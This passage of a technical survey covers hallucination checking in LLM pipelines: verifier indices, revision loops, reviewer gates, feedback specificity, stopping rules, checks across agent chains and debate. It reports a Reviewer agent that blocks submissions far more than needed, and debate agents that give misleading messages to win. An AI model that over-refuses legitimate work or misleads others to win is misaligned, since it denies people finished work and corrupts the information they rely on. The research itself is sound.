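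Marin computed the index for 5,000 answers from HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, using five embedding models. The index averaged 1.19 for valid answers and 0.91 for hallucinated ones. When one valid and one hallucinated answer were paired at random, the valid one scored higher 78% to 82% of the time, depending on the embedding model. The index works less well when the question and source have similar embeddings, because the two angles then cannot differ much.

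The index fails when a false answer is on the right subject. On TruthfulQA, where the false answers are common misconceptions, the same comparison gave 47.8%, no better than chance. "The seasons come from the Earth's tilt" and "The seasons come from the Earth's distance from the Sun" concern the same subject, so their embeddings lie close together. The index measures whether an answer engages with its source, not whether it is true. The demonstration page for groundlens, Marin's open-source version, includes this warning and sends such cases to a second detector.

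*Design Loops, Not Prompts* (Marin, 2026) then put the index and a companion score inside a revision loop. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 120 HaluEval questions from memory, and GPT-5.5 graded the final answers. When the index flagged an answer, the software showed Opus the source and asked for a rewrite. Both loops ran for at most three rounds.

| Condition | Access to the source | Hallucinated answers |
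|---|---|---|
| One answer from memory | none | 40.0% |
| Self-critique | none | 43.3% |
| Index as verifier | verifier, and writer after a flag | 19.2% |
| One answer with the source in view | writer from the start | 5.8% |

The winning verifier was the only one that had the source. Marin acknowledges this and says the test was not meant to show that geometry beats self-critique when both have the same information. A language model that could read the source while checking might have matched or beaten the index. Asking Opus to reconsider without new information had no clear effect, since the gap between 40.0% and 43.3% is only four answers.

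Giving the writer the source at the start worked much better than either loop. Much of the gap between 5.8% and 19.2% probably comes from wrong answers that passed the index check, because Opus never saw the source for those. When a relevant document is available, the writer should have it before anyone builds a verifier around it. The test covers only one writer and one benchmark, and an earlier run with a different model did not show the same gain.

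### When the evidence misleads

A verifier that searches trusted collections first is less likely to approve an error that also appears in its source, but a trusted page can still be out of date or address a slightly different question.

Haque and colleagues examined the 65 cases in which the judge preferred Llama's unaided answer to the one from their tiered search. In about 14, the question had a false premise. When asked about Lionel Messi winning a second World Cup, the system found reports of Argentina's victory in 2022 and confirmed the second win, although Messi has won only one. The reports were genuine and relevant, but no agent had checked the word "second". Haque and colleagues recommend testing whether a question has an answer before searching for one. In about nine cases, the model strayed from the question to a side topic in a retrieved document, and in about four, it misread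 a table or other structured text.

Evidence can also make true claims look false. The system's highest rate of unsupported claims, 33.1%, was on questions about global statistics. Haque and colleagues attribute this mostly to answers and sources that used different units or years. Each mismatch has a large effect on the rate because each answer contained only two or three claims. They suggest accepting figures that are close enough, which would reduce false alarms but could also let through wrong numbers that are near the right ones.

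A verifier is less likely to make mistakes if it compares dates and units before values. Suppose a draft correctly gives a city's population as 1.2 million in 2020, and the verifier finds a page that gives 1.3 million for 2024. A verifier that compares only the numbers will return "contradicted", and the reviser may change the sentence to 1.3 million in 2020. The sentence would then be false, even though it cites a real page that contains the figure.

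## How a critic's verdict changes the final answer

A false claim can remain in the final text even after a checker has correctly flagged it and given good evidence. The reviser may never receive the verdict, may find it too vague to use, or may read it and leave the sentence unchanged, or the loop may end before any agent acts on it. Each of these failures lowers the repair rate in the formula for one round of checking. If a checker catches 90% of false claims but the reviser repairs only one in ten of those flagged, the round removes 9% of the false claims.

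### Approval gates

An approval gate lets an answer go forward only when a designated agent approves it. *LiRA* (2025), a system that writes literature reviews, has a typical one. A reviewer agent assesses each outline or section and sends it back with feedback if it falls short. To prevent an endless loop, the work goes forward after three rounds even if the reviewer has rejected it every time.

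An automatic check can get errors corrected without blocking edits. *PaperAnchor* (2026) tested an agent that writes scientific papers, using drafts with planted errors in the numbers. Without a check, the agent left in close to half of the errors that made the paper's own method look better and about seven in ten of the neutral ones. When software reported wrong numbers after each edit, none of the planted errors remained. Software that refused edits with wrong numbers did equally well but took more than twice as many turns, because the agent had to retry the refused edits.

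### A team with its roles removed

A gate can do more harm when it also controls whether a team gets any outside feedback. Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Division of Labor*, studied such a gate in a team with a Planner, an Executor and a Reviewer, all running on the same model. The team has at most six cycles to solve a problem:

1. The Planner breaks the problem down, the Executor solves it, and the Reviewer decides whether the answer is ready.
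2. If the Reviewer approves, the software submits the answer to an evaluator, a model that has the correct answer. If not, the next cycle begins without outside feedback.
3. A right answer ends the run. After a wrong one, the evaluator returns a verdict and a hint, which all three agents see in the next cycle.
4. If the team never submits, the evaluator grades its last answer when the cycles run out.

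The researchers compared three versions of the team that had different role instructions but the same call budget. In the first, the agents had ordinary role prompts. In the second, all three agents received the same prompt, which said only that they were one of three agents solving the problem together and asked for their current best answer. The third agent could still approve or withhold the answer. The third version enforced the roles through message formats, so the Planner had no field for an answer. The researchers tested all three versions on competition mathematics from the Omni-MATH benchmark, and the first two also on college science problems.

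Without roles, the agents no longer divided the work. On the mathematics problems, all three agents gave their own final answer in at least 85% of first cycles for every model, compared with at most 12% when they had roles. Most of the increase came from the Planner solving the problem instead of planning. The first submitted answer was no less accurate without roles. Google's gemma-4 got 80.2% of first answers right in both cases, Llama-3.3 stayed at about 31%, and OpenAI's gpt-oss gained five points.

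When the first graded answer was wrong, the team without roles recovered (ended with the right answer) more often than the team with roles in all five combinations of model and subject. With gemma-4 on mathematics, it recovered in 60.9% of these runs, compared with 22.2% for the team with roles, and final accuracy was 92.1% without roles and 84.6% with them. The team without roles also submitted more answers after a wrong first one, as the table shows.

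| Model and subject | Submissions per run, with roles | Submissions per run, without roles | Runs in which the team with roles never submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4, mathematics | 1.27 | 3.20 | 84 of 316 |
| gpt-oss, mathematics | 2.10 | 3.53 | 51 of 463 |
| Llama-3.3, mathematics | 0.32 | 2.71 | 205 of 276 |
| gemma-4, science | 1.95 | 3.62 | 3 of 118 |
| gpt-oss, science | 2.68 | 3.95 | 1 of 124 |

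With gemma-4 on mathematics, 53% of the Reviewer's refusals to approve came before the team had submitted anything. The prompt forbade approval immediately after a failed submission, but that rule accounts for only 19% of the refusals. In later cycles where the Reviewer was free to approve, it refused 75% of the time, compared with 4% for the third agent in the role-free team. Yang and colleagues think it plausible that an agent told to criticise will look for flaws.

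To test the effect of the Reviewer's control over submission, researchers kept the role prompts word for word but had the software submit the team's answer in every cycle, whatever the Reviewer decided. On 400 mathematics problems with gemma-4, this raised the recovery rate from 0.198 to 0.613 and final accuracy from 81.8% to 91.0%. The team without roles had a recovery rate of 0.549 on the same problems, not detectably different from the rate with forced submission. Much of the performance loss from assigning roles therefore came from the Reviewer's control over submission, at least for this model, though the researchers ran the test only once.

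The study provides no evidence that the role-free team made better use of each verdict. When the researchers cut off its runs at the number of verdicts the other team had received, the difference in recovery fell to less than one percentage point. This comparison is coarse because neither team can recover in a run cut off after a single failed verdict.

Feedback mattered far more than roles. Hiding the evaluator's messages from gemma-4's role-free team cut its recovery rate from 60.9% to 5.1%, and in 84.5% of failed runs the team never changed its answer. Many systems deliver feedback through a slot in the role prompt, so a researcher who deletes the prompt may also delete the feedback, and then credit the roles with an improvement that came from the feedback.

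Using a message format to enforce the roles made the Reviewer approve more often, and Llama-3.3's recovery rate rose from 1.4% to 13.9%. But between 8% and 17% of runs never finished, because the agents used up their retries on messages that broke the format. When those runs were counted as wrong, gemma-4's final accuracy fell by 2.3 points and the other two models' accuracy did not change significantly. Excluding the unfinished runs would have made accuracy appear to rise for all three models.

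These results come from mathematics and science problems, and the evaluator had the correct answers. Each run also ended as soon as the team submitted a right answer, the same advantage that early self-correction loops got from an answer key. The lesson applies to factual writing only where outside feedback is reliable. If an evaluator accepts 10% of wrong answers and its mistakes are independent, a team that submits four wrong answers has a 34% chance of getting at least one accepted, compared with 10% for a team that submits one. A cautious Reviewer also saves money if each evaluation takes an hour of an expert's time.

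For a factual report, the closest equivalent to forced submission would be checking every draft against sources without waiting for a critic to approve it. This would probably help if the check makes few mistakes, but the experiment did not test it.

### Whether criticism changes the answer

The agent that writes the next answer may not use the criticism it receives. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by several of the same researchers, measured a reviewer's precision (the share of its warnings that point to a real error) separately from how often its criticism changed the answer. The study tested gpt-oss on 4,181 Omni-MATH problems in two kinds of team. In one, a pipeline of Planner, Executor and Reviewer, the Executor received the Reviewer's advice as a separate message. In the other, three agents discussed and worked on one shared answer, which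 all of them had to approve.

| | Pipeline | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that pointed to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Useful criticism followed by a changed answer | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Repair rate after review | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Right answers kept after a false alarm | 92% | 71% |
| Final accuracy | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The pipeline had the more precise reviewer but the less accurate final answers. In one run, the reviewer supplied a corrected answer, but the pipeline submitted the old one.

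Ignoring criticism protects right answers from false alarms. As a rough estimate, if the rates in the table apply to each warning, then out of 100 warnings the pipeline would repair about four wrong answers and change one right answer, while the discussion would repair 18 and change ten. The discussion has the larger net gain, but only because most of its warnings are correct. The "strong" checker in the earlier worked example flagged nine true claims for every seven false ones, a precision of 44%. At that precision, the discussion would repair about 13 wrong answers and change 16 right ones, so it would do better to ignore the reviewer.

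The two designs differ in more than how criticism reaches the solver. For example, the discussion used about 50% more tokens, and its approval rules made changes to the shared answer more likely. The researchers therefore also tried changing only how the pipeline delivered criticism. Requiring the Executor to acknowledge the criticism reduced the share of useful criticism that changed the answer from 33.6% to 17.5%, and final accuracy from 85.2% to 82.5%. The Executor could meet this requirement without changing its answer.

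Placing the criticism directly in the Executor's working context raised final accuracy to 86.3%. But only 22.7% of useful criticism changed the answer, more than with forced acknowledgement but less than in the original pipeline. This is weak evidence that placement alone solves the problem. In a smaller test with Gemma 3, the pipeline's reviewer was again more precise (88.1% compared with 72.2%), and its useful criticism again changed the answer less often (9.2% compared with 74.2%). However, the overall ranking of the designs changed, so accuracy does not depend only on how often useful criticism changes the answer.

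Some models also struggle to make corrections they are given. *Feedback Friction* (2025) found that models resisted outside feedback and that attempts to reduce this resistance helped only modestly. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a program report every remaining fault in a draft, so poor feedback could not explain a failure. The tasks set constraints such as exact word counts and required words, and each model had up to eight revisions. The 19 models' average success rates ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

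The gap remains when both models revise the same first drafts. Given drafts written by Qwen3 14B, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 84.6% of the time and Qwen3 14B only 15.8%. Failed runs often repeated an earlier draft word for word. Developers should therefore test the reviser on known errors before trying a better critic. The strongest models now follow exact instructions of this kind almost perfectly, so the quality of the criticism is more likely to limit their results. Correcting a fact can still be harder than adjusting a word count, because the reviser may need evidence it does not have.

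### Specific and generic feedback

A verdict is easier to act on when it identifies the error. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026) tested this on agents that fill in the details of a tool call, such as the date of a flight. They counted a detail as hallucinated if the user had never supplied it, even if it was plausible. A detector blocked suspect calls and returned either a generic message, which said only that the call was blocked because of a hallucination, or a specific one, which also named the detail at fault.

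| | No check | Generic message | Specific message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executed details that were correct | 49.7% | 66.1% | 69.8% |
| Required details the agent supplied correctly | 54.8% | 41.9% | 54.4% |
| Correct calls blocked | – | 9.4% | 2.9% |
| Blocked agents that recovered | – | 23.9% | 37.0% |

Generic blocking made the executed calls safer but reduced how much of the task the agent completed. Specific blocking gave slightly more safety with almost no loss of completeness. After a generic message, the agent often guessed again and sometimes changed a detail that had been right, whereas an agent that knows a date is missing can ask the user for it. Even so, most agents did not recover after a specific message. The study covers tool calls, where the missing detail can be identified and the user can supply it, whereas a false sentence in a report may contain several errors and the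 agent may have no one to ask about them.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) compared finer grades of feedback. They planted errors in answers to difficult questions, mostly about software and mathematics, for example by swapping one programming library's name for another's. A large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) then revised the answers. The table shows how often each model fixed the planted error.

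| Feedback to the reviser | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a request to improve the answer | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| The answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Each extra level of detail in the feedback helped, especially for the weaker model. The model that planted the errors also wrote the feedback, so the suggested fix was always based on the original answer. A real critic can propose a wrong fix, and a reviser that follows instructions well may copy it into the text. A critic without evidence for a replacement should probably describe the problem and leave the correction to an agent that can search.

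The same pattern appears with hallucinations that models produced on their own, though the effect is smaller. In *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2025) used a detector that uses a model's internal activations to find claims its source documents do not support. They asked Llama2-7B to revise its answers after either a general warning or a warning that marked the suspect words. Human annotators found hallucinations in 32 of 45 original answers, 28 after the general warning and 25 after the specific one. A difference of three answers could easily be chance, but ratings of all 450 answers by three model judges put the three sets in the same order.

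Vague warnings can also do harm. In *HalluScope* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, telling one model that its previous answer might be wrong raised its hallucination score from 54.2 to 64.4. More detailed diagnoses improved accuracy more. This agrees with the earlier finding that vague warnings made a model less likely to reject a false claim in its own reasoning.

An aggregator that chooses between drafts can discard a successful correction. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at planted errors that Gemini 3 Flash had fixed only when it received feedback, and had the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro compare the revisions made with and without feedback. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the corrected version in only 54.6% of cases. The revisions made without feedback contained more stylistic changes, which it tended to favour. An aggregator should therefore receive the checker's verdict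 along with the drafts, so that it doesn't have to find the error again.

### When to stop

Every extra round costs money and gives the reviser another chance to damage a true claim. The simplest rule is to stop after a fixed number of rounds. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) found that gains from self-refinement shrank with each round on all three models tested, while the cost rose at a roughly constant rate. A stopping rule that used the same threshold in every round did better than a fixed number of rounds.

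Another common rule is to stop when the critic approves, but the number of rounds then depends heavily on how readily it does so. In *ATLAS* (2026), the critic often accepted the first draft, so on most questions the loop ended after one call for feedback. In Shrivastava's *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026), waiting for approval meant running all six permitted rounds.

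Shrivastava proposes stopping when the meaning of the draft stops changing. Software converts each draft into an embedding, *e*, and measures its distance from the previous one:

$$d_t = 1 - \cos(e_t, e_{t-1})$$

The distance is zero when the two embeddings point in the same direction. The loop stops once the distance has been below 0.06 for two rounds in a row. For one question about whether two plant names are both genera, the distances after the second, third and fourth drafts were 0.144, 0.027 and 0.007, so the loop stopped after the fourth.

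Shrivastava generated six drafts for each of 60 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several passages, and compared stopping rules by applying each one to the same drafts. The writer and critic both had the relevant passages. A model scored each draft from 0 to 1 on a mixture of faithfulness to the passages, relevance and related measures, so the score is not a count of false claims.

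| Stopping rule | Average rounds | Token cost compared with six rounds | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| After six rounds | 6.0 | – | 0.670 |
| When the critic approves | 6.0 | no change | 0.670 |
| When the meaning is stable | 3.9 | −38% | 0.666 |
| After three rounds | 3.0 | −53% | 0.671 |
| Combined rule, with a quality score every round | 2.4 | +129% | 0.666 |
| After the first draft | 1.0 | −86% | 0.700 |
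| Best-scoring draft, chosen afterwards | 2.7 | +170% | 0.785 |

The meaning-based rule saved 38% of the tokens with no detectable loss of quality. But always stopping after three rounds saved more and scored about the same, so the result does not show that measuring meaning is worthwhile. The combined rule, which also stopped when quality stopped rising, ran for fewer rounds but used more than twice as many tokens as the full loop because a judge model had to score every draft.

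The first draft had the best score of any practical rule, though its lead over six rounds was not statistically significant. The much higher score in the last row suggests that a better draft often existed but none of the rules selected it. Part of that gain is probably not real, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. HotpotQA answers are short, and the writer, critic and judge were all the same small model, so a long report with a stronger critic might benefit from more rounds.

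A draft can stop changing and still be wrong, because a false date that the writer and critic both treat as correct will remain through every round. A rule that stops the loop once the draft's embedding barely changes could also stop it while the reviser is still correcting dates, since changing a single digit has little effect on the embedding.

For factual writing, it makes more sense to base the stopping rule on the claims themselves. The loop could end when the verifier has checked every claim in the latest draft against evidence and has no unresolved objections, or when it reaches a maximum number of rounds. If claims are still in dispute at that limit, the software can delete them or mark them for a human reader. Sending the draft forward unmarked would discard the verifier's unresolved objections.

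## Where in a chain of agents to place the check

Many systems arrange their agents in a chain, where each agent works from the previous one's output. If the first agent passes on a false claim, later agents may build on it. A developer can run a check at every handoff or only on the finished text. A single check at the end takes less computation, but by then the false claim may have changed and become harder to recognise.

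### How a false figure changes form

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) traces one error through a chain of four agents that writes financial reports. The error is in Boeing's cost of goods sold, which is actually $63.1 billion.

1. The researcher, which extracts figures from company filings, gives the cost as $71.2 billion.
2. The analyst, which sees only the researcher's text, calculates that costs rose 8.3% over the year.
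3. The writer reports "significant cost headwinds" and puts the rise down to supply chain disruptions.
4. The reviewer, which has no source documents, checks only whether the report agrees with itself, and approves it.

Anyone with the filing can catch the researcher's error by comparing one number, but a verifier also needs the previous year's cost and has to redo the calculation to catch the analyst's error. In the example, that earlier cost was about $65.7 billion, so the true figure would mean a 4% fall in costs. The writer has explained a rise that did not happen. If a later agent removes the $71.2 billion figure to save space, the false percentage and the explanation remain.

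### Checks at every handoff

Singh and Pawar tested this on 140 questions from FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings with known answers. For each question, a program altered two or three numbers in the researcher's text right after its turn, 346 in all. The program shifted amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. The Boeing error is a shift of only 12.8%, so it may be an illustration rather than one of the 346.

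The first experiment used a chain of agents running on GPT-4o mini and measured how many of the planted errors a verifier could find after each agent. One verifier was GPT-4o, which looked for suspicious claims without any reference material. The other was a program that compared numbers with those in the correct answers, the evidence passages and the researcher's unaltered text.

| Text checked | Found by GPT-4o | Found by the program | Found by either |
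|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer's | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

In the second experiment, other models checked only the researcher's text and found between 51.4% (Llama 3 70B) and 87.0% (Qwen3.5-397B) of the errors. They caught altered percentages more easily than altered dollar amounts, because a company's costs can be overstated by 15% and still look plausible. Singh and Pawar give no false-alarm rate for any of these models, so some may have scored well by flagging many correct statements too.

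The third experiment used Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared three arrangements: no check, the number-matching program run once on the finished report, and the same program run after each of the first three agents. In the last arrangement, the program marked wrong values and passed corrections to the next agent.

| | No check | End check | Check at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
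| Reports free of them | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Correction rate | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The handoff checks flagged 266 values as errors. In 87 of these cases, the wrong value was removed but the next agent did not carry over the correction, which left a gap in the report. Singh and Pawar attribute most of the lower quality score to these gaps, since only one of the 266 flagged values was correct. The model that scored quality judged internal consistency and had no reference figures, so it could not give a report credit for accuracy.

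The size of the loss in quality is doubtful. The end check did not change the text, so the arrangements with no check and with an end check produce reports in the same way, yet their scores differ by 0.28. That is more than the 0.23 difference between no check and handoff checks.

### An end check that could not correct anything

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of verification matters more than whether a system verifies at all. Their comparison does not isolate timing, because no agent came after the end check to correct the errors it could detect. The end check therefore could not lower the survival rate, and the difference of 2.3 points is presumably due to chance.

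A developer who found errors in a finished report would normally send it to a reviser. In the first experiment, the program still found 67.1% of the planted errors at the end of the chain, so a reviser would have had many errors to fix. If, hypothetically, an end check caught 80% of the surviving errors and a reviser repaired 80% of those, survival would fall from 60.7% to about 22%, which would remove most of the advantage of handoff checks.

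The handoff checks also had reference figures. A working system would have to find the right line in the right filing and would face the retrieval problems described earlier, so 16.2% is closer to a best case. Every planted error entered just before the first check, which favours checking early. A check on the researcher's text can't catch a cause that the writer makes up, such as Boeing's supply chain disruptions.

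The reviewer's failure follows from its lack of sources. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, write the probability of a wrong decision as

$$R = V(H) + e(H)$$

Here *H* is the information available, *V* is the lowest risk anyone could achieve with it, and *e* is the extra risk from using it badly. Rereading the same reports can reduce only *e*, while opening a source record can also reduce *V*. The theory covers planning from accurate but incomplete reports, so applying it to false reports is an extrapolation. Still, a reviewer that has only a consistent story about $71.2 billion cannot discover the true cost by reading more carefully.

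### The survival formula

Singh and Pawar also propose a formula for chains of any length. If *s*ₖ is the share of errors that escape check *k*, the share that survives a chain of *n* agents is

$$P(\text{survival}) = \prod_{k=1}^{n-1} s_k$$

Their three checks missed 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% of the errors, so the formula gives 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893, or 10.6%.

Multiplying the checks' miss rates gives the share of errors that escape every check if each rate is calculated over only the errors that escaped the earlier checks. Singh and Pawar instead calculated every rate over all 346 errors, so the product is correct only if the checks are independent. Independent checks would together have caught about 89% of the errors, but the actual checks caught 76.9%.

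The check after the researcher caught 261 of the 346 errors (75.4%) and missed 85. Independent later checks would have caught about 48 of those 85, but the actual ones caught five. All three checks used the same program with the same kind of reference figures, so if it failed to match a number once, it would probably fail again. A second check adds more if it misses different errors from the first, as it might if it recalculated percentages instead of matching figures.

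Repeating the check was still useful, for another reason. The table shows how many planted figures were in the text at each point.

| Text | No check | Check at every handoff |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Analyst's | 92.2% | 70.2% |
| Writer's | 65.9% | 24.6% |
| Reviewer's | 60.7% | 16.2% |

The check after the researcher flagged three quarters of the errors, yet 70.2% were still in the analyst's text. The check after the analyst then flagged about 179 errors, at least 174 of them for the second time, and the largest drop in errors came at the next step. This second check seems to have helped mainly by repeating earlier flags. Singh and Pawar advise developers to prioritize the earliest check, but they never ran the chain with that check alone, and these figures suggest that doing so would lose much of the benefit.

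They also call the check after the writer uneconomic because it caught only 10.7% of the errors, but only 24.6% were left by then. Of the planted figures still in the text when each ran, the three checks caught roughly 78%, 74% and 43%. Turning figures into narrative seems to make errors harder to find, but much less than the 89.3% escape rate suggests.

The same problem affects the fall in GPT-4o's detection rate from 72.0% to 50.9%. No verifier can find a number that a later agent has left out, and without any checks the share of planted figures in the text fell from 96.8% to 60.7%. The formula ignores this loss, so it gives a survival rate of 100% for a chain without checks. It also treats every flagged error as removed. The first mistake raises the estimated survival rate and the second lowers it, which helps explain how the formula came as close as it did to the measured 16.2%.

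### A chain in which the hallucination score fell

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, report what looks like the opposite result. They ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 of three on ten topics, including photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. No agent had the role of checker. Each later agent received the original question and all earlier answers, then wrote an updated answer. Over three agents, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 to 0.272, while factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

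The hallucination score is not a share of false claims. It combines a language model's judgement with a rule-based score, which for each claim is

$$r = \frac{(1 - s) + \lambda\psi}{1 + \lambda}$$

Here *s* is the similarity between the claim's embedding and that of the nearest reference fact, *ψ* measures resemblance to known patterns of hallucination, and *λ* is the weight given to *ψ*. A vague sentence close to a reference fact gets a lower (better) score than a true detail that the reference facts omit, so agents can lower the score by making an answer vaguer.

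Jamshidi and colleagues matched claims between successive answers and classed 35.2% of the changes as corrections and 19.4% as a weakening of a hallucinated claim. But the later agents also deleted 11.4% of claims and damaged or needlessly removed another 3.8% that had been factual. The chain had the best hallucination score of the methods compared but the worst accuracy, below the 0.792 of a single agent and the 0.815 of a single agent with retrieved documents.

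The order of the models also contributed to the fall. In the main runs, GPT-5.3 evidently always went first and Llama 3 70B always third, because GPT-5.3's average score equals the mean of the two first-agent scores to six decimal places and Llama's equals the third agent's score. In a separate test of different orders, chains ending with Llama finished at 0.263 or 0.271, and chains ending with GPT-5.3 at 0.326 or 0.338. The choice of last model doesn't explain the whole fall, since even the chains ending with GPT-5.3 scored below the 0.418 that GPT-5.3 averaged when it went first.

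The two studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the result:

| | Singh and Pawar | Jamshidi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the errors | A program plants them | The models make them |
| What later agents see | The previous agent's text | The question and all earlier answers |
| What later agents do | Calculate, narrate and review | Rewrite the same answer |
| What the study measures | Whether planted figures remain and can be found | Closeness to reference facts, and a model's judgement |

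A later agent can correct a mistake about photosynthesis because the subject is in every model's training data. One company's costs for one year are much less likely to be there, and Singh and Pawar's analyst had only the researcher's figures to work from. Despite its title, *The Hallucination Snowball* also found fewer planted errors after each agent. The two studies conflict mainly over whether the surviving errors become harder to find, which Jamshidi and colleagues did not measure.

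### Repeating an error and reporting it

Scoring can even make errors appear to spread. Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, withdrew a claim from the paper's first version, which had reported that sharing every agent's output with its teammates raised the hallucination rate from 0.492 to 0.658 and had called this contamination.

The agents were planning a trip, and the booking agent had instructions to give the wrong destination. If the planner writes, "The booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona," a judge that flags any statement at odds with the facts counts this as a hallucination, although the planner has caught the error. Rodrigues had three models label the saved outputs of a later version of the experiment. Sharing raised the rate by 0.20 when they counted every mention of a wrong value, but the change was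 −0.02, which is not distinguishable from zero, when they counted only values that an agent asserted as its own.

Of 50 outputs from teammates exposed to the wrong destination, 49 presented it as another source's claim and one gave the right destination. The prompts had asked agents to point out discrepancies, so such attribution may be less common without that instruction. People have not yet checked the models' labels. With Llama agents, two of 40 outputs adopted the error.

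A program that searches a report for a planted number has the same weakness. It would count the sentence "The $71.2 billion in the notes does not match the filing" as a surviving error. It would also pass a report that dropped the $71.2 billion but kept the 8.3% rise.

### Errors that enter later, and the cost of checking

Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Sherlock*, injected faults at every position in more than 100 workflows. Faults in the last step did the most damage to the final result, followed by faults in the first step. Faults in the middle did the least, because later agents could often correct them. Ro and colleagues therefore prioritize checking the last step, then the first, then the steps that combine the most inputs.

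This is nearly the opposite of Singh and Pawar's advice, but each result partly depends on where the researchers put the errors. A fault in the last step is almost certain to affect the result, because no later agent can correct it. In addition, *Sherlock* measures accuracy on mathematics, coding and instruction-following, not false claims in prose.

Checking every step with a language model can be slow and expensive. In the tests by Ro and colleagues, a single verifier multiplied a step's running time by up to 28.9 and its cost by up to 53.2. Their system saves time by letting later agents continue while the verifier works. If the verifier changes the answer substantially, the system discards the later work and restarts from the corrected step. Singh and Pawar's number-matching program added about 0.9 seconds for all three checks and made no model calls. A check like this can run at every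 handoff, and a developer can keep language-model checks for the finished text and the steps that feed many others.

### Keeping the original figures for the final check

Singh and Pawar argue that a check at the end of the chain fails because earlier steps have destroyed the information needed to verify the original claim. This happens because the agents pass on only rewritten text, which a system can avoid.

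Passing text along does little harm if the agents only copy. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) had models relay briefs of twelve facts through six handoffs. A strong model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, preserved at least 97.3% of the facts in every message format tested, while a model with 1.5 billion parameters preserved between 61% and 82%. When Zeng planted a wrong name in the small model's chains, it was still there three handoffs later in 83% to 100% of the chains, about as often as correct names were. The error did not detectably affect the other facts, but none of them depended on the name in the way that Boeing's growth rate depends on its costs.

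A developer could therefore send the researcher's figures and their sources down the chain unchanged, alongside the other agents' prose. The final verifier could then compare $71.2 billion directly with the filing. Singh and Pawar mention structured handoffs as an alternative but did not test them.

Microsoft's VeriTrail instead stores every intermediate text and works backwards from the final answer. For each claim, a model selects supporting or contradicting sentences from the texts used to produce that answer and gives a verdict. It then repeats this with the inputs to those texts, until it reaches the source or has returned "not fully supported" a set number of times in a row. In the Boeing case, the writer's, analyst's and researcher's texts would all support the $71.2 billion but the filing would not, which would show that the researcher introduced the error. VeriTrail detected hallucinations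 better than the standard methods Microsoft compared it with, on summaries of novels and answers drawn from news articles. However, when the error is found this late, the analyst and the writer must redo whatever they built on the false figure.

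## Debate and panels of several agents

In a debate or a panel, all the agents work on the same question instead of passing work down a chain. They read one another's answers, so each can check the rest. This can remove a false claim that only one agent makes, but it does little to correct an error that all the agents share. It can also lead an agent to abandon a right answer.

### How the protocols work

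Symmetric debate gives every agent the same role. It goes back to Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. If the question is when the Brooklyn Bridge opened, a debate among three agents might run like this:

1. Each agent answers alone. Two answer 1883 and one answers 1893.
2. The software copies each agent's answer into the other agents' prompts and asks for an updated answer.
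3. Each agent writes a new answer. The agent that answered 1893 will probably switch.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a fixed number of rounds. If the agents still disagree, a vote usually settles the answer.

Other protocols give the agents opposed roles and have a judge decide. *ART* (2026), a claim-checking system with a Supporter, an Attacker and a Judge, credits the idea to a 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues. In Multi-Persona, a 2023 system by Liang and colleagues, an "angel" and a "devil" each give an answer, and the judge can end the debate once it is satisfied.

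In a panel, the agents have different specialities, such as radiology and surgery, and a moderator summarises their discussion and writes the conclusion. The moderator can have a lot of influence. In one version of ChatEval, another 2023 system, a summary of each round replaces the record of what the agents wrote, so agents in later rounds don't see objections that the summary omits.

*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a review of 141 studies, found that most researchers had settled by convention on one narrow design, in which every agent reads every other agent's full answer and a vote decides the final answer. They had not systematically compared this design with the alternatives.

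Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* that agents with opposed positions produce misleading messages to win, while agents that seek consensus discard useful disagreements too early. Their protocol, which has the agents collaborate and rewards informative, truthful messages, did better than earlier protocols at tasks such as detecting errors.

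### The early results

Du and colleagues tested debate with a 2023 version of ChatGPT, mostly using three agents and two rounds. In one test, agents wrote short biographies of 524 computer scientists. A single agent scored 66.0%, a single agent that reviewed its own answer scored 68.3%, and debate scored 73.8%. On 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the same three setups scored 63.9%, 57.7% and 71.1%, respectively.

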